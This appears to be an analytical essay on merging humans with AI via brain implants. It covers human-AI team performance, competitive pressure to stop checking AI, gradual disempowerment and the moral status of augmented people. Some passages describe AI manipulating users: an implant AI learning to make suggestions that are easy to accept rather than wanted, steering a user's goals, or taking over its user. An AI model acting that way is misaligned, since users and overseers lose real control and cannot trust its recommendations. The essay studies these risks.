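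If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person reviewing its answers has to be at least 99 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a correct answer, or the results will get worse. A reviewer who caught half of the mistakes but wrongly overruled 1% of the correct answers would do more harm than good. So people can become less useful as AI improves, even if their own judgement stays the same.

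Explanations from the AI, which might be expected to help people choose when to overrule it, made no significant difference across these experiments, and neither did statements of the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues think it might work better to give each partner the parts of a task that it does best. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

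The kind of task also mattered. Teams did 0.27 worse than the better partner alone at choosing between fixed options, but 0.19 better at creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. In creative work, a person might supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decisions was.

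The results varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to any particular team. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories. A person can question a modern chatbot, argue with it or ask it to try again, but couldn't do so with most of those systems.

### When a person still has something to add

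The pattern in these experiments has a theoretical explanation. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a proof by Donahue and colleagues that, in their model, a team can't beat both partners if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. A person who is worse than the AI on average can therefore still help, but only if they do better on some kinds of case, perhaps because they know something the AI hasn't been told.

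A more recent experiment, reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), found such a benefit with language models. It compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order, all starting from a conventional planning algorithm's recommendation: a person decided, a language model decided, or a person decided after seeing the model's proposal. The human and AI teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the other two, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment covered only three patterns of demand, but it is a direct counterexample to the idea that people can no longer improve on a language model's work.

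### Forecasting

AI has recently caught up with professionals at forecasting world events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points that summer, far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

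Metaculus warned after the spring contest against reading such a result as a tie, because 99 questions are too few to show that the teams were equally good. The result does show that the gap has shrunk a great deal. A similar claim about another contest is more disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells such people's forecasts, but the objection is sound. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals answered the same new questions as the bots.

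These contests set people against AI, so they don't measure how well a mixed team would do. In theory, a mixed team should have a clear advantage when its members are about equally good. Suppose a person and a bot are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their forecasts then has a typical error 13% smaller than either forecast alone, because some of their errors cancel out.

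This advantage disappears if the bot pulls far enough ahead. Let *a* be the bot's typical error, *h* the person's, and *r* the correlation between their errors. The most accurate average gives the person's forecast a weight of

(*a*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*).

The weight on the person's forecast is one half when the two are equally accurate, and it falls to zero when *a* equals *rh*. With a correlation of 0.5, the person's forecast adds nothing once the bot's errors are half the size of the person's. If AI keeps improving, there may be only a few years in which a mixed team of forecasters is clearly the best choice. Such a team also doesn't need implants, because the two forecasts can simply be averaged.

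### Ming's "cyborgs"

The neuroscientist Vivienne Ming has found some evidence that close cooperation can do much better than an average. In 2025 she had students at the University of California, Berkeley, use AI to predict events on Polymarket, a website where people bet on things like oil prices and elections. Fortune's *AI's cyborg problem* (2026) describes three ways the students worked.

Most of them simply submitted the AI's answer. Among those whose brain activity Ming recorded, a signal associated with mental effort dropped by about 40%. Others used the AI to confirm what they already believed, and did worse than AI alone. A small group, whom Ming calls cyborgs, suggested hunches for the AI to test against the evidence, then revised their ideas and tried again. They beat both the best individual people and the best AI models working alone, and roughly matched the odds on Polymarket,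 where bettors have a lot of money at stake.

This is the best evidence so far for the kind of partnership advocates of merging have in mind. But the students took part when AI forecasters were much weaker than now. On Metaculus that year, the professionals still had their 20-point lead, so a good human forecaster could have been the stronger partner. If so, one would also expect a gain based on the older experiments. Nobody knows whether the same students would beat the AI of late 2026.

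Ming's result also gives most people little reason to merge with AI. Ming estimates that only 5% to 10% of the population would work with AI in this way, and attributes their success to curiosity, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), intellectual humility and skill at seeing other points of view. They did about as well with a cheap AI model that could run on a phone as with a leading one. A faster connection to AI would not make someone more willing to change their mind, and although some employers already require staff to use AI, they can't require them to have these traits.

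### AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a skill that people might expect to keep for longer: deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. A separate AI wrote all the code, so that only the quality of the research decisions would differ. Each participant could use one specialised AI chip for up to 40 hours.

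The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the AI models with the best human attempt at each. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 20 to reach the same result, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

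The experts were working in a team with AI in a limited sense, since an AI carried out their experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The study therefore shows that research was less efficient when a person made every decision than when AI did. It did not test how an expert would have done with advice from Opus 5.5.

There are signs that such a team might have done better than either partner. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. An expert who only pointed out unreliable results might have saved it some wasted effort. None of the 540 AI solutions the study classified contained an entirely new component, but neither did any of the human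 ones.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a fourfold enhancement would lose its advantage in six months. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so a fourfold gain in quality would last almost two and a half years. How long an enhanced researcher could keep up would depend on whether speed or the best possible result mattered more in the work.

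### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof has 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

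Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked on a simpler problem, and found the right setting to try them on the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including a crucial one about how many times to repeat a certain construction.

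Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone, since it took several months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. This has some support from an earlier attempt, in which Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and it failed, though it did find a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. But nobody has tested whether the November version of Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge.

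The account shows that a person's contribution can be decisive even when the AI does most of the work, but it is one participant's description of a single success, so it can't show how often this happens. Few people could have made Alpöge's contribution, which came mainly at the beginning, when there were many possible directions and no quick way to check which was right. Claude became more useful once the direction was clear.

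### Tasks without a clear score

In the November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but if they are right about the chasm, most of the evidence above understates the value of human judgement. A chess game has a winner, a computer can check a proof, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but nobody can score a city's choice between a new hospital and a new school in the same way.

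Jaffe and Sherburn tested a mild version of this difficulty. On four of their problems, they stopped telling the models how well each attempt had scored or exactly how they would score the final result. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had scores and might also have done worse without them. Still, the result is what one would expect if AI depended heavily on clear feedback.

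People therefore seem most likely to remain useful partners in open-ended work, but that is also where their usefulness is hardest to check. If a manager overrules an AI's business plan, the company can't follow both plans and compare the results. So firms might keep people in charge who make decisions worse, or remove people whose judgement they need.

Some open-ended decisions also depend on what people want, and their wishes count even if an AI could predict them accurately. But this is a reason to give people a say, whether or not they have an implant.

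### Screens and implants

All the teams described here used ordinary screens and keyboards, so the results show what human judgement can add to AI but don't show how an implant would change that. A direct connection might save a little reading and typing time, but it would make a team more accurate only if it helped the person correct more of the AI's mistakes or overrule fewer of its correct answers. An implant that improved people's thinking might do that, but no existing device does.

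To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare people connected to an AI by an implant with equally able people using the same AI on a screen, and both groups with the AI alone. The comparison between implant and screen users matters most to people who decline an implant. If human judgement added nothing to the AI's work, neither group would outperform the AI alone. But an employer could get the same benefit from someone without an implant if human judgement added a lot and a screen conveyed it well enough.

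An implant would give merged people an advantage only in work where their judgement improved the AI's decisions and a screen was too slow to convey it. Air combat might be an example, though the time a person takes to think is a handicap there too.

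## Pressure on merged people to delegate more to the machine

Two merged people with identical implants could still work at very different speeds, because each would decide how much their AI may do without asking. The one who required fewer confirmations would work faster, since their AI would spend less time waiting for a human brain to respond. So even after everyone had an implant, competition would put pressure on anyone who insisted on checking what their AI did.

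### Two loan officers

Suppose two merged loan officers each have an AI that assesses an application in one minute. The first officer spends another four minutes reviewing the AI's reasons and decides 12 applications an hour. The second accepts every recommendation and decides 60. Each decision earns the bank $10. The AI is wrong 1% of the time, each mistake costs the bank $200, and the first officer catches half of the mistakes.

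The first officer brings in $108 an hour and the second $480. Checking every application would pay only if a mistake cost more than about $890. If the AI became ten times as reliable, that figure would rise to about $8,900.

This assumes that the bank has plenty of applications and pays for the mistakes itself. With few applications, speed would matter less. But if the mistakes mostly hurt applicants the AI wrongly rejects, the bank has even less reason to pay for checks.

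### From routine tasks to goals

Delegation would probably start with tasks that nobody minds giving up. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), people with brain implants used a robot arm to pick up blocks and a ball. One of them rated the average difficulty at 2.4 with computer guidance and 8.8 without it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a newer system in which the user wears an EEG cap and an AI uses a camera to work out what they are trying to reach. All four participants were faster with the AI. A man paralysed from the waist down moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the AI and could not complete the task without it. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the AI also made him 3.9 times as fast at hitting targets with a cursor,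 and the other participants 2.1 times as fast.

Users give up little control here. As Science Media Centre Spain explains, once the goal is clear, the movements are often much the same, and a user can see if the arm reaches for the wrong block. The loan officer would give up similarly little by letting the AI collect bank records and fill in forms.

Next she lets it make judgements, such as whether an applicant is likely to repay. At first she reads its reasons and sometimes disagrees. Because it is nearly always right, she reads them less and less, and her own skill fades. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) describes how the device could make this worse. If the AI adapts to how quickly a user accepts its suggestions, it may learn to make suggestions that are easy to accept, even when they are further from what the user wants. Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting".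 It can be recognised when a short-term measure such as speed improves while a lasting goal, chosen in advance, suffers. Researchers have not yet tested this hypothesis.

Finally, the AI starts to set the goals. Perhaps the officer once told it to favour small local firms, even at some cost to profit. It now proposes giving profit more weight and supports this with an analysis she can't follow. niplav expects this kind of difficulty as AI systems think in increasingly alien concepts, which someone would have to translate into human ones. The officer approves the change because the AI's earlier proposals worked well.

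A person controls a decision only if they would notice that it went against their wishes and could then stop it. The officer can do both with routine tasks, since a missing bank record is easy to spot. As she delegates judgements, she loses control once she can no longer tell a bad recommendation from a good one. She can still veto recommendations, but she doesn't know which ones to veto. Handing over the goals then makes the loss hard to reverse, because she no longer has her own standard for judging the results.

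She might not notice any of this. Musk expects merged people to experience the AI's solutions as their own ideas, so she could feel in charge throughout. The connection might also change what she wants. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) suggest in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that an extension built like the brain might preserve a person's values, whereas programs very unlike the brain could lead to "cyborg values" that differ from ordinary human ones.

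### Bostrom's outsourcers

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a similar process much further. He imagines a society of brain emulations, or uploads, which copy themselves and buy mental skills from one another. An upload stops doing arithmetic because a specialist firm does it better, then hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it lets "certified executive-modules" read its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads outcompete them over time.

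The result could be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but competition has eliminated friendship, art, play and anything else that does not raise output. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but these tastes may not stay useful. They might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom suspects that advanced beings would have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, such as an audit.

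Unlike uploads, merged people would still have a living brain, which would presumably stay conscious however much they delegated, so the first scenario fits them badly. They also couldn't copy themselves as uploads could, so competition would have to work through hiring, investment and imitation, which are slower. The second scenario is more plausible, since a merged worker who suppressed boredom and the wish to see friends could work longer hours than one who didn't. Bostrom also points out that a group can survive but still lose out if its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. That seems the more likely fate of merged people who insisted on making their own decisions.

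Bostrom argues that individuals can't prevent this by holding back, because those who don't will prevail. A ban on outsourcing would sacrifice its benefits, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep the qualities people value. He doubts the market alone would protect such minds. More productive rivals might seize their property or get the law changed, their own values might drift over the generations, and people who wanted them to survive might each leave others to pay.

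A single country could pass the tax, but it would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code, provided it could enforce its rules.

The conclusion holds only if competition between countries is fierce enough that inefficient ones lose out. So far, competition has often been weaker than that, and rich countries have kept weekends and pensions for generations. But their rivals' workers also needed rest, and AI would not. Bostrom does not claim that the bleak outcome is likely, and he warns that a singleton could itself become a permanent global tyranny.

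### Gradual disempowerment

Bostrom's tax would need governments that still cared about protecting people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken governments' reasons to care. On this account, institutions serve people partly because they can't function without them. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. People also influence institutions through their votes and what they buy, but they would have less influence if AI did the work. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

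This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power, because firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that relax it. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to go back.

Even if merged people remained workers, taxpayers and soldiers, institutions would depend on them only for what the human part added. In the earlier illustration of Hanson's argument, the AI earned $1,000 a day alone and a person added $100, so a strike by merged workers would cost the firm only 9% of its income. A worker who owned the AI could withdraw it too, but the firm could probably rent another copy. Merged soldiers would likewise be a weaker check on a government if their AI could fire before they had time to object.

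Merging could also hide how much people delegate to the machine. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Statisticians would probably count a merged manager's salary as human earnings and the manager's decisions as human decisions, even if the machine had made those decisions and the manager had only approved them.

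The theory rests on a historical analogy that has exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. But Musk and Altman assume the same, so advocates of merging can't easily use this objection.

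### Paying to keep control

Some people would accept slower decisions to keep control, and Nagarajan expects users to differ in how much control they would trade for speed. This could work well in private life, where a merged person could take as long as they liked to decide where to live or what to read, because nobody would replace them for being slow.

Keeping control at work would be expensive. The careful loan officer brings in $372 an hour less than her colleague, and few employees could afford to make up the difference. Someone with enough savings could refuse to delegate and live like Bostrom's hobbyists. But wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position. Rich people might therefore keep control of their own lives for a long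 time while losing their say in how society develops.

### Customers and courts

People might prefer a human decision, especially in medicine or criminal justice, and some would pay extra for it. But they couldn't tell how much of a merged doctor's diagnosis came from the doctor. Unless someone could verify this, doctors who delegated everything could charge the same premium and treat more patients.

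Courts can change the incentives more directly. If they made the bank pay $1,000 for each mistake, the officer who checks nothing would bring in nothing on average, while the careful officer would bring in $60 an hour. This approach wouldn't require anyone to act against their interests, so it should work better under competition than an appeal to restraint. But the penalties would have to rise as the AI became more reliable, or checking would stop being worthwhile.

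A rule that a named person must be responsible for each decision is weaker, because signing takes much less effort than reviewing. A regulator could test whether officers check applications by mixing faulty ones in with the real ones and seeing who rejects them.

Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory oversight as mostly a stopgap. The more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may grow richer and more powerful. This objection is weaker for lending than for exports or warfare, because a country can apply its lending rules to every bank that lends there, including foreign ones, but cannot impose its rules on rivals in export markets or on an enemy's army.

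### An AI that keeps its user informed

Nagarajan proposes that an AI-assisted BCI should act quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives when it is uncertain, and ask for confirmation or hand back control when a mistake could be serious. Researchers could test whether assistance is eroding users' control by feeding the same brain signals to different versions of the AI and asking users which results they recognise as their own.

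This could make limited checking competitive. Suppose the loan officer's AI flags 5% of applications as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its mistakes. If she reviews only those and catches half of the mistakes in them, she can decide 50 applications an hour. When a mistake costs $500, she brings in $350 an hour, compared with $300 for an officer who checks nothing and $90 for one who checks everything. When a mistake costs $200, the officer who checks nothing still brings in more than she does, $480 an hour compared with $440.

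But the officer can then review only what the AI chooses to flag, so her control depends on the AI being honest and recognizing when it might be wrong. She also has to understand the cases she sees. A short summary might leave out the consideration that would have changed her mind, and a full explanation might take days to read. An aligned AI would try not to mislead her and might serve her interests very well, but her control over it would still depend on how much of its work she could follow.

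As another safeguard, Bostrom suggests that people who modify their own minds could make a "safety pact", which authorises someone they trust to reverse a modification if it has changed them in ways they wouldn't have approved of beforehand. A merged person could let a friend reduce the AI's authority on the same terms. The pact would have little downside until the friend used it, but the merged person could then lose their job. Even if the friend restored the AI's old settings, the brain might not return to its old habits.

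### Keeping pace and keeping control

Musk and Altman want merged people to keep up with AI and to keep control of their future. Competition would reward people for keeping up even if they lost control by doing so. A merged person who stopped checking the AI's work might be nearly as fast as autonomous AI, but would rely on it as completely as anyone who used it through a screen. They could also be in more danger because, as niplav warns, an AI that can send signals directly into the nervous system might be able to take over the person more easily.

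Selective checking would preserve some control as long as the AI was honest and people could understand the cases it referred to them. But neither condition requires an implant. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and act fast enough to compete. Someone who declined to merge could use such a delegate too.

People who accepted an implant to avoid being left behind would soon face a similar choice about how much to delegate to it. Even after the surgery, a loan officer could lose her job to colleagues who supervised their implants less closely if she refused to do the same, much as she might have lost it earlier by refusing the implant.

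## Whether augmented people would disempower those who decline

People who merged with AI could stay competitive by handing more decisions to it, while those who declined would live among neighbours who worked faster and earned more. That alone would not disempower them. Most people today are poorer and less talented than somebody else, yet they still choose where to live and how to vote. People who declined to merge would lose those choices only if augmented people stopped needing their work, made their votes irrelevant, denied them equal rights or used force against them.

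### Earning a living by trade

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose that in an hour an augmented person can produce 100 units of analysis or 10 of care, while an unaugmented person can produce 1 unit of either. The augmented person gives up 10 units of analysis for each unit of care, but the unaugmented person gives up only 1, and so has what economists call a comparative advantage in care. Both gain if they trade a unit of care for any amount of analysis between 1 and 10 units.

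If one unit of care trades for 5 units of analysis, an unaugmented person who spends an hour on care gets 5 units of analysis, instead of the 1 they could have produced themselves. The augmented person trades 50 units of analysis, which take half an hour to produce, for 10 units of care that would have taken them an hour to provide. Both gain from the trade, even though the unaugmented person is worse at both tasks.

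An unaugmented carer makes at most 10 units an hour, a tenth of what an augmented analyst makes, and might make as little as a hundredth. The price of care depends on how many people decline. Suppose augmented people want 1,000 units of care an hour. If only 300 people have declined, augmented people have to provide the other 700 units themselves, and will pay almost 10 to avoid providing one more. If 3,000 have declined, most of them can't find work as carers, and they undercut one another until the price is close to 1. Unlike in the earlier contest for a single job, people who decline do better as more others enhance, because augmented people are customers as well as rivals.

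### What trade does not guarantee

A carer who gains from trade may still not earn a living wage. If food and shelter cost the equivalent of 6 units of analysis for every hour worked, a carer who earns 5 is better off with the job than without it, but can't live on the wage.

Land could be the hardest thing for people who decline to afford. Suppose that before augmentation everyone earned 8 units a day and paid 2 in rent. Afterwards, an unaugmented carer earns 40 units a day and an augmented analyst earns 800. If analysts still spend a quarter of their income on space, and want larger homes or second ones, they can offer up to 200 units a day for the land under the carer's flat. The carer, whose income has risen fivefold, can buy more of nearly everything except housing. People who declined but already owned land would gain a lot from the rise in its price.

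Workers whose productivity has hardly changed often share in economic growth. A barber in Zurich earns many times as much as one in Delhi for much the same haircut, largely because Swiss barbershops have to compete for staff who could work in a bank or a factory instead. But people who declined implants couldn't take augmented analysts' jobs, so employers who hired them as carers would have much less reason to raise their pay.

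Autonomous AI is a bigger threat. If it supplies care for half a unit of analysis, few customers will pay a person more, and the carer would do better to produce analysis by hand for 1 unit an hour. But AI would be producing analysis too, so an hour of the person's work would be worth only what it cost to have AI do the same amount, perhaps a few cents. Computing power is limited, so there might still be tasks that nobody thought worth giving to AI, but the pay might not cover food. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers would presumably still have chosen a horse over a tractor at some price, but that price was less than the cost of keeping the horse.

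The safest jobs would be those in which customers pay for a human being's time. An hour of company takes anyone an hour to provide, and an augmented person who provides it gives up the 100 units of analysis they could have produced in that hour, so someone who declined an implant could charge much less. This work could support many people if customers preferred human company to AI and could afford it.

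Unlike horses, people can own shares and land, and governments can pay them benefits. Losing their earnings would therefore not disempower people who declined enhancement unless they also had no property and could not get political support.

### Votes that no longer matter

People who declined might keep the vote but no longer understand what they were voting on. Douglas points out that adults deny children the vote and run political institutions that some people with cognitive disabilities can't understand, and that most people think adults are entitled to do both. By the same reasoning, people with greatly enhanced minds might claim a right to set up institutions too complicated for everyone else to understand.

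Recent history offers some evidence against disempowerment. In 2018 Spain restored the vote to about 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness whom courts had disqualified, and in 2019 Germany's constitutional court struck down a similar exclusion. Democracies have become less willing to make the vote depend on ability. Ordinary AI could also help. If augmented legislators wrote a 3,000-page bill overnight, an unaugmented citizen could ask an AI what was in it, but would have to trust the answer.

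Wealth may be a more likely source of unequal influence. In a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on the outcome after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. Later researchers pointed out that the middle class and the rich had disagreed on only about a tenth of those questions, and the rich had won 53% of the disagreements. This suggests that people who declined would often get the policies they wanted, because many augmented people would want the same ones. They would be most at risk on questions that divided the two groups, such as whether to tax augmented people to support everyone else.

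People who decline would also start out as a large majority. If most of the Americans who told Pew they would not want a brain chip kept refusing one, then for many years no political party could ignore them. Their influence would shrink as more people accepted the device, and it could shrink sooner if governments came to depend mainly on AI for revenue and security, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

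### Silver and Fukuyama on a divided society

The best-known picture of a society split by enhancement is in *Remaking Eden* (1997), where the Princeton molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. About a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry enhanced genes and control business, the media and science, while the "Naturals" do low-paid service work. The two groups rarely intermarry, and they eventually become separate species. Silver thought parents' wishes and the global market would make the technology impossible to stop, and he did not call for a ban.

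His scenario applies much less well to brain implants, because children do not inherit them, and the child of a couple who declined could still get one. A hereditary class could form if rich parents had their children implanted early and poor parents couldn't afford to, but that division would be social, and a government could reduce it.

Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, warns that equality might be the first victim of efforts to remake human beings, and asks, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" He argues that liberal societies grant equal rights because they believe everyone shares a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Americans took a long time to extend this belief to women and black people, and it might not survive if some people altered that essence.

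Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that one group can gain recognition without another losing it. When Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who were not white, nobody else had to give it up. Fukuyama was asking what rights people left behind would have. The magazine Reason calls his worry an "X-Men-like fantasy", after the comic-book mutants, but people could lose rights without any battle between mutants and humans. Bostrom's examples also all concern groups who had lower status, whereas augmented people would have higher status and might demand more than equality.

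### Whether enhancement could raise moral status

Philosophers have asked whether such a demand could ever be justified. A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right, and most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep. In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), Allen Buchanan argued that enhancement could not lift anyone above the status of a person. On the account he favours, people are persons because they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. Everyone who passes this threshold has the same status, even though some reason better than others, so improving someone's reasoning would not raise their status. Buchanan admits that there might be a higher threshold that people cannot imagine, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes one.

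Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there may be a further threshold of moral status, above the one for persons. All human beings might belong to one moral class without that class being the highest, just as a language school can put everyone with moderate Spanish in one class, despite the differences between them, and still have an advanced class above it. Agar calls members of a higher moral class "post-persons". Agar suggests that nobody can describe what would qualify them, because the qualification would be a form of reasoning that anyone who understood it properly would already have.

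A higher status must also affect how others may treat its holder. Agar draws on Jeff McMahan's view that nobody is absolutely inviolable. It might be right, for example, to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If so, inviolability comes in degrees. Perhaps it would be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 10,000 others, but wrong to kill a post-person to save the same number.

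Agar's positive argument is inductive. Rocks have no moral weight, sheep have some, and people have more. Since there is no limit to how far reasoning could improve, Agar thinks it unlikely that people have the highest possible moral weight.

Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and people differ from sheep because they can also answer for what they do. Each level of moral standing brings a new kind of capacity, so the pattern gives little reason to expect another level from more of the same capacity, such as an implant that made someone a hundred times faster at analysis. Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that people do not ordinarily give extra moral weight to those who are more rational or who feel joy and pain more intensely, but he can't rule out that a future being might have some wholly new capacity that humans cannot imagine.

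Schwitzgebel also notes that an AI person might split into a hundred copies and later recombine, which makes it unclear whether to count it as one person or a hundred. People who had merged with an AI could raise the same question if they ran many copies of their AI half. If a court or parliament counted every copy, one merged person might outweigh dozens of people who had declined.

### What a higher status would permit

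Agar believes post-persons are possible but that it would be wrong to create them. Even if they behaved perfectly, they could be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people. People experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and many think this is justified. Post-persons might be equally justified in experimenting on unaugmented humans, who would be good models of their diseases. The humans would probably not benefit from the research either. If research on monkeys leads to an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, every human patient gets priority over monkeys with the disease. Nobody has a duty to create beings with such strong claims, so Agar concludes that people should avoid creating them.

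Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a flaw in Agar's comparison with how people treat animals. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans only as morality allows, but people often treat animals worse than that. The right comparison is with a world in which people never mistreated animals. Animals in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed, especially if morality required people to compensate them for any harm.

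Douglas adds that the harms might be justified even without compensation, because the lives of post-persons could be extremely good. If a godlike observer could add people to a world that contained only animals, it might be right to do so even though the animals would suffer. This may be a good defence of creating post-persons, but people who decline augmentation would be in the position of the animals, so it does not help them. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) also concludes that Buchanan's answer to the objection fails, so he does not think they can rely on it.

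Gray reverses Agar's view in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, arguing that radically enhanced people would have a lower moral status because they would be less vulnerable. Another option is to abandon levels of moral status and ask only what each being has to lose. An unaugmented person's life and freedom would then still matter a great deal, however capable their augmented neighbours were.

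None of these philosophers shows that a brain implant would give its owner a higher moral status. But augmented people could still believe they were superior and act on that belief, as slave owners did without any sound argument for it.

### Equal rights and unequal ability

The law in liberal countries gives equal basic rights to people of very unequal ability. A physicist has no legal claim to a less intelligent neighbour's house, and the law protects someone with a severe intellectual disability from murder as fully as it protects anyone else. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) discusses the common belief that people with severe cognitive limitations are as inviolable as everyone else. If people have these rights even when their abilities are below the normal human level, they should not lose them because others rise above it.

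George Annas and Lori Andrews argue that human rights depend on membership of the human species. IEET's *Humanism for personhood* quotes their call for a treaty against heritable genetic enhancement, which they fear could lead to a new species. In the same piece, James Hughes replies that rights should belong to persons of any species. People who declined implants would qualify for rights on either view, since they would be both human and persons.

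But the separation of rights from ability is fairly recent and has sometimes broken down. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people it considered mentally deficient, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century. Southern states used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting until the 1960s. In both cases officials could present exclusion as a judgement about competence. If people without implants came to seem incompetent, a government might first bar them, with plausible reasons, from driving or serving on juries, and later from holding office.

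### Force

The most extreme warning comes from a 2002 article by Annas, Andrews and Rosario Isasi. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, they predict that genetically altered "posthumans" would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might foresee this and attack first. They therefore wanted the law to treat human cloning and heritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity.

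Bostrom argues that societies always contain groups that could overpower others, and that laws and police forces exist to stop them. For example, the tallest 90% of people could kill the shortest 10%, but they don't. Enhanced people would also probably vary widely, with no sharp line between them and everyone else, which would make it harder for them to form a single hostile group.

Height is a convenient example for Bostrom, because few people feel loyalty to others of the same height. Mass killing has usually followed divisions of religion, ethnicity or politics, and it has not required a large difference in ability. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers murdered their neighbours with machetes. Government organisation and years of propaganda against the victims made this possible. A difference in intelligence would therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. The danger would be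 greater if people's identities came to depend on whether they had an implant.

Laws can also fail to protect the weaker side when the stronger side wants something badly enough. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Settlers still wanted the land, and six years later the army removed the Cherokee, about 4,000 of whom died.

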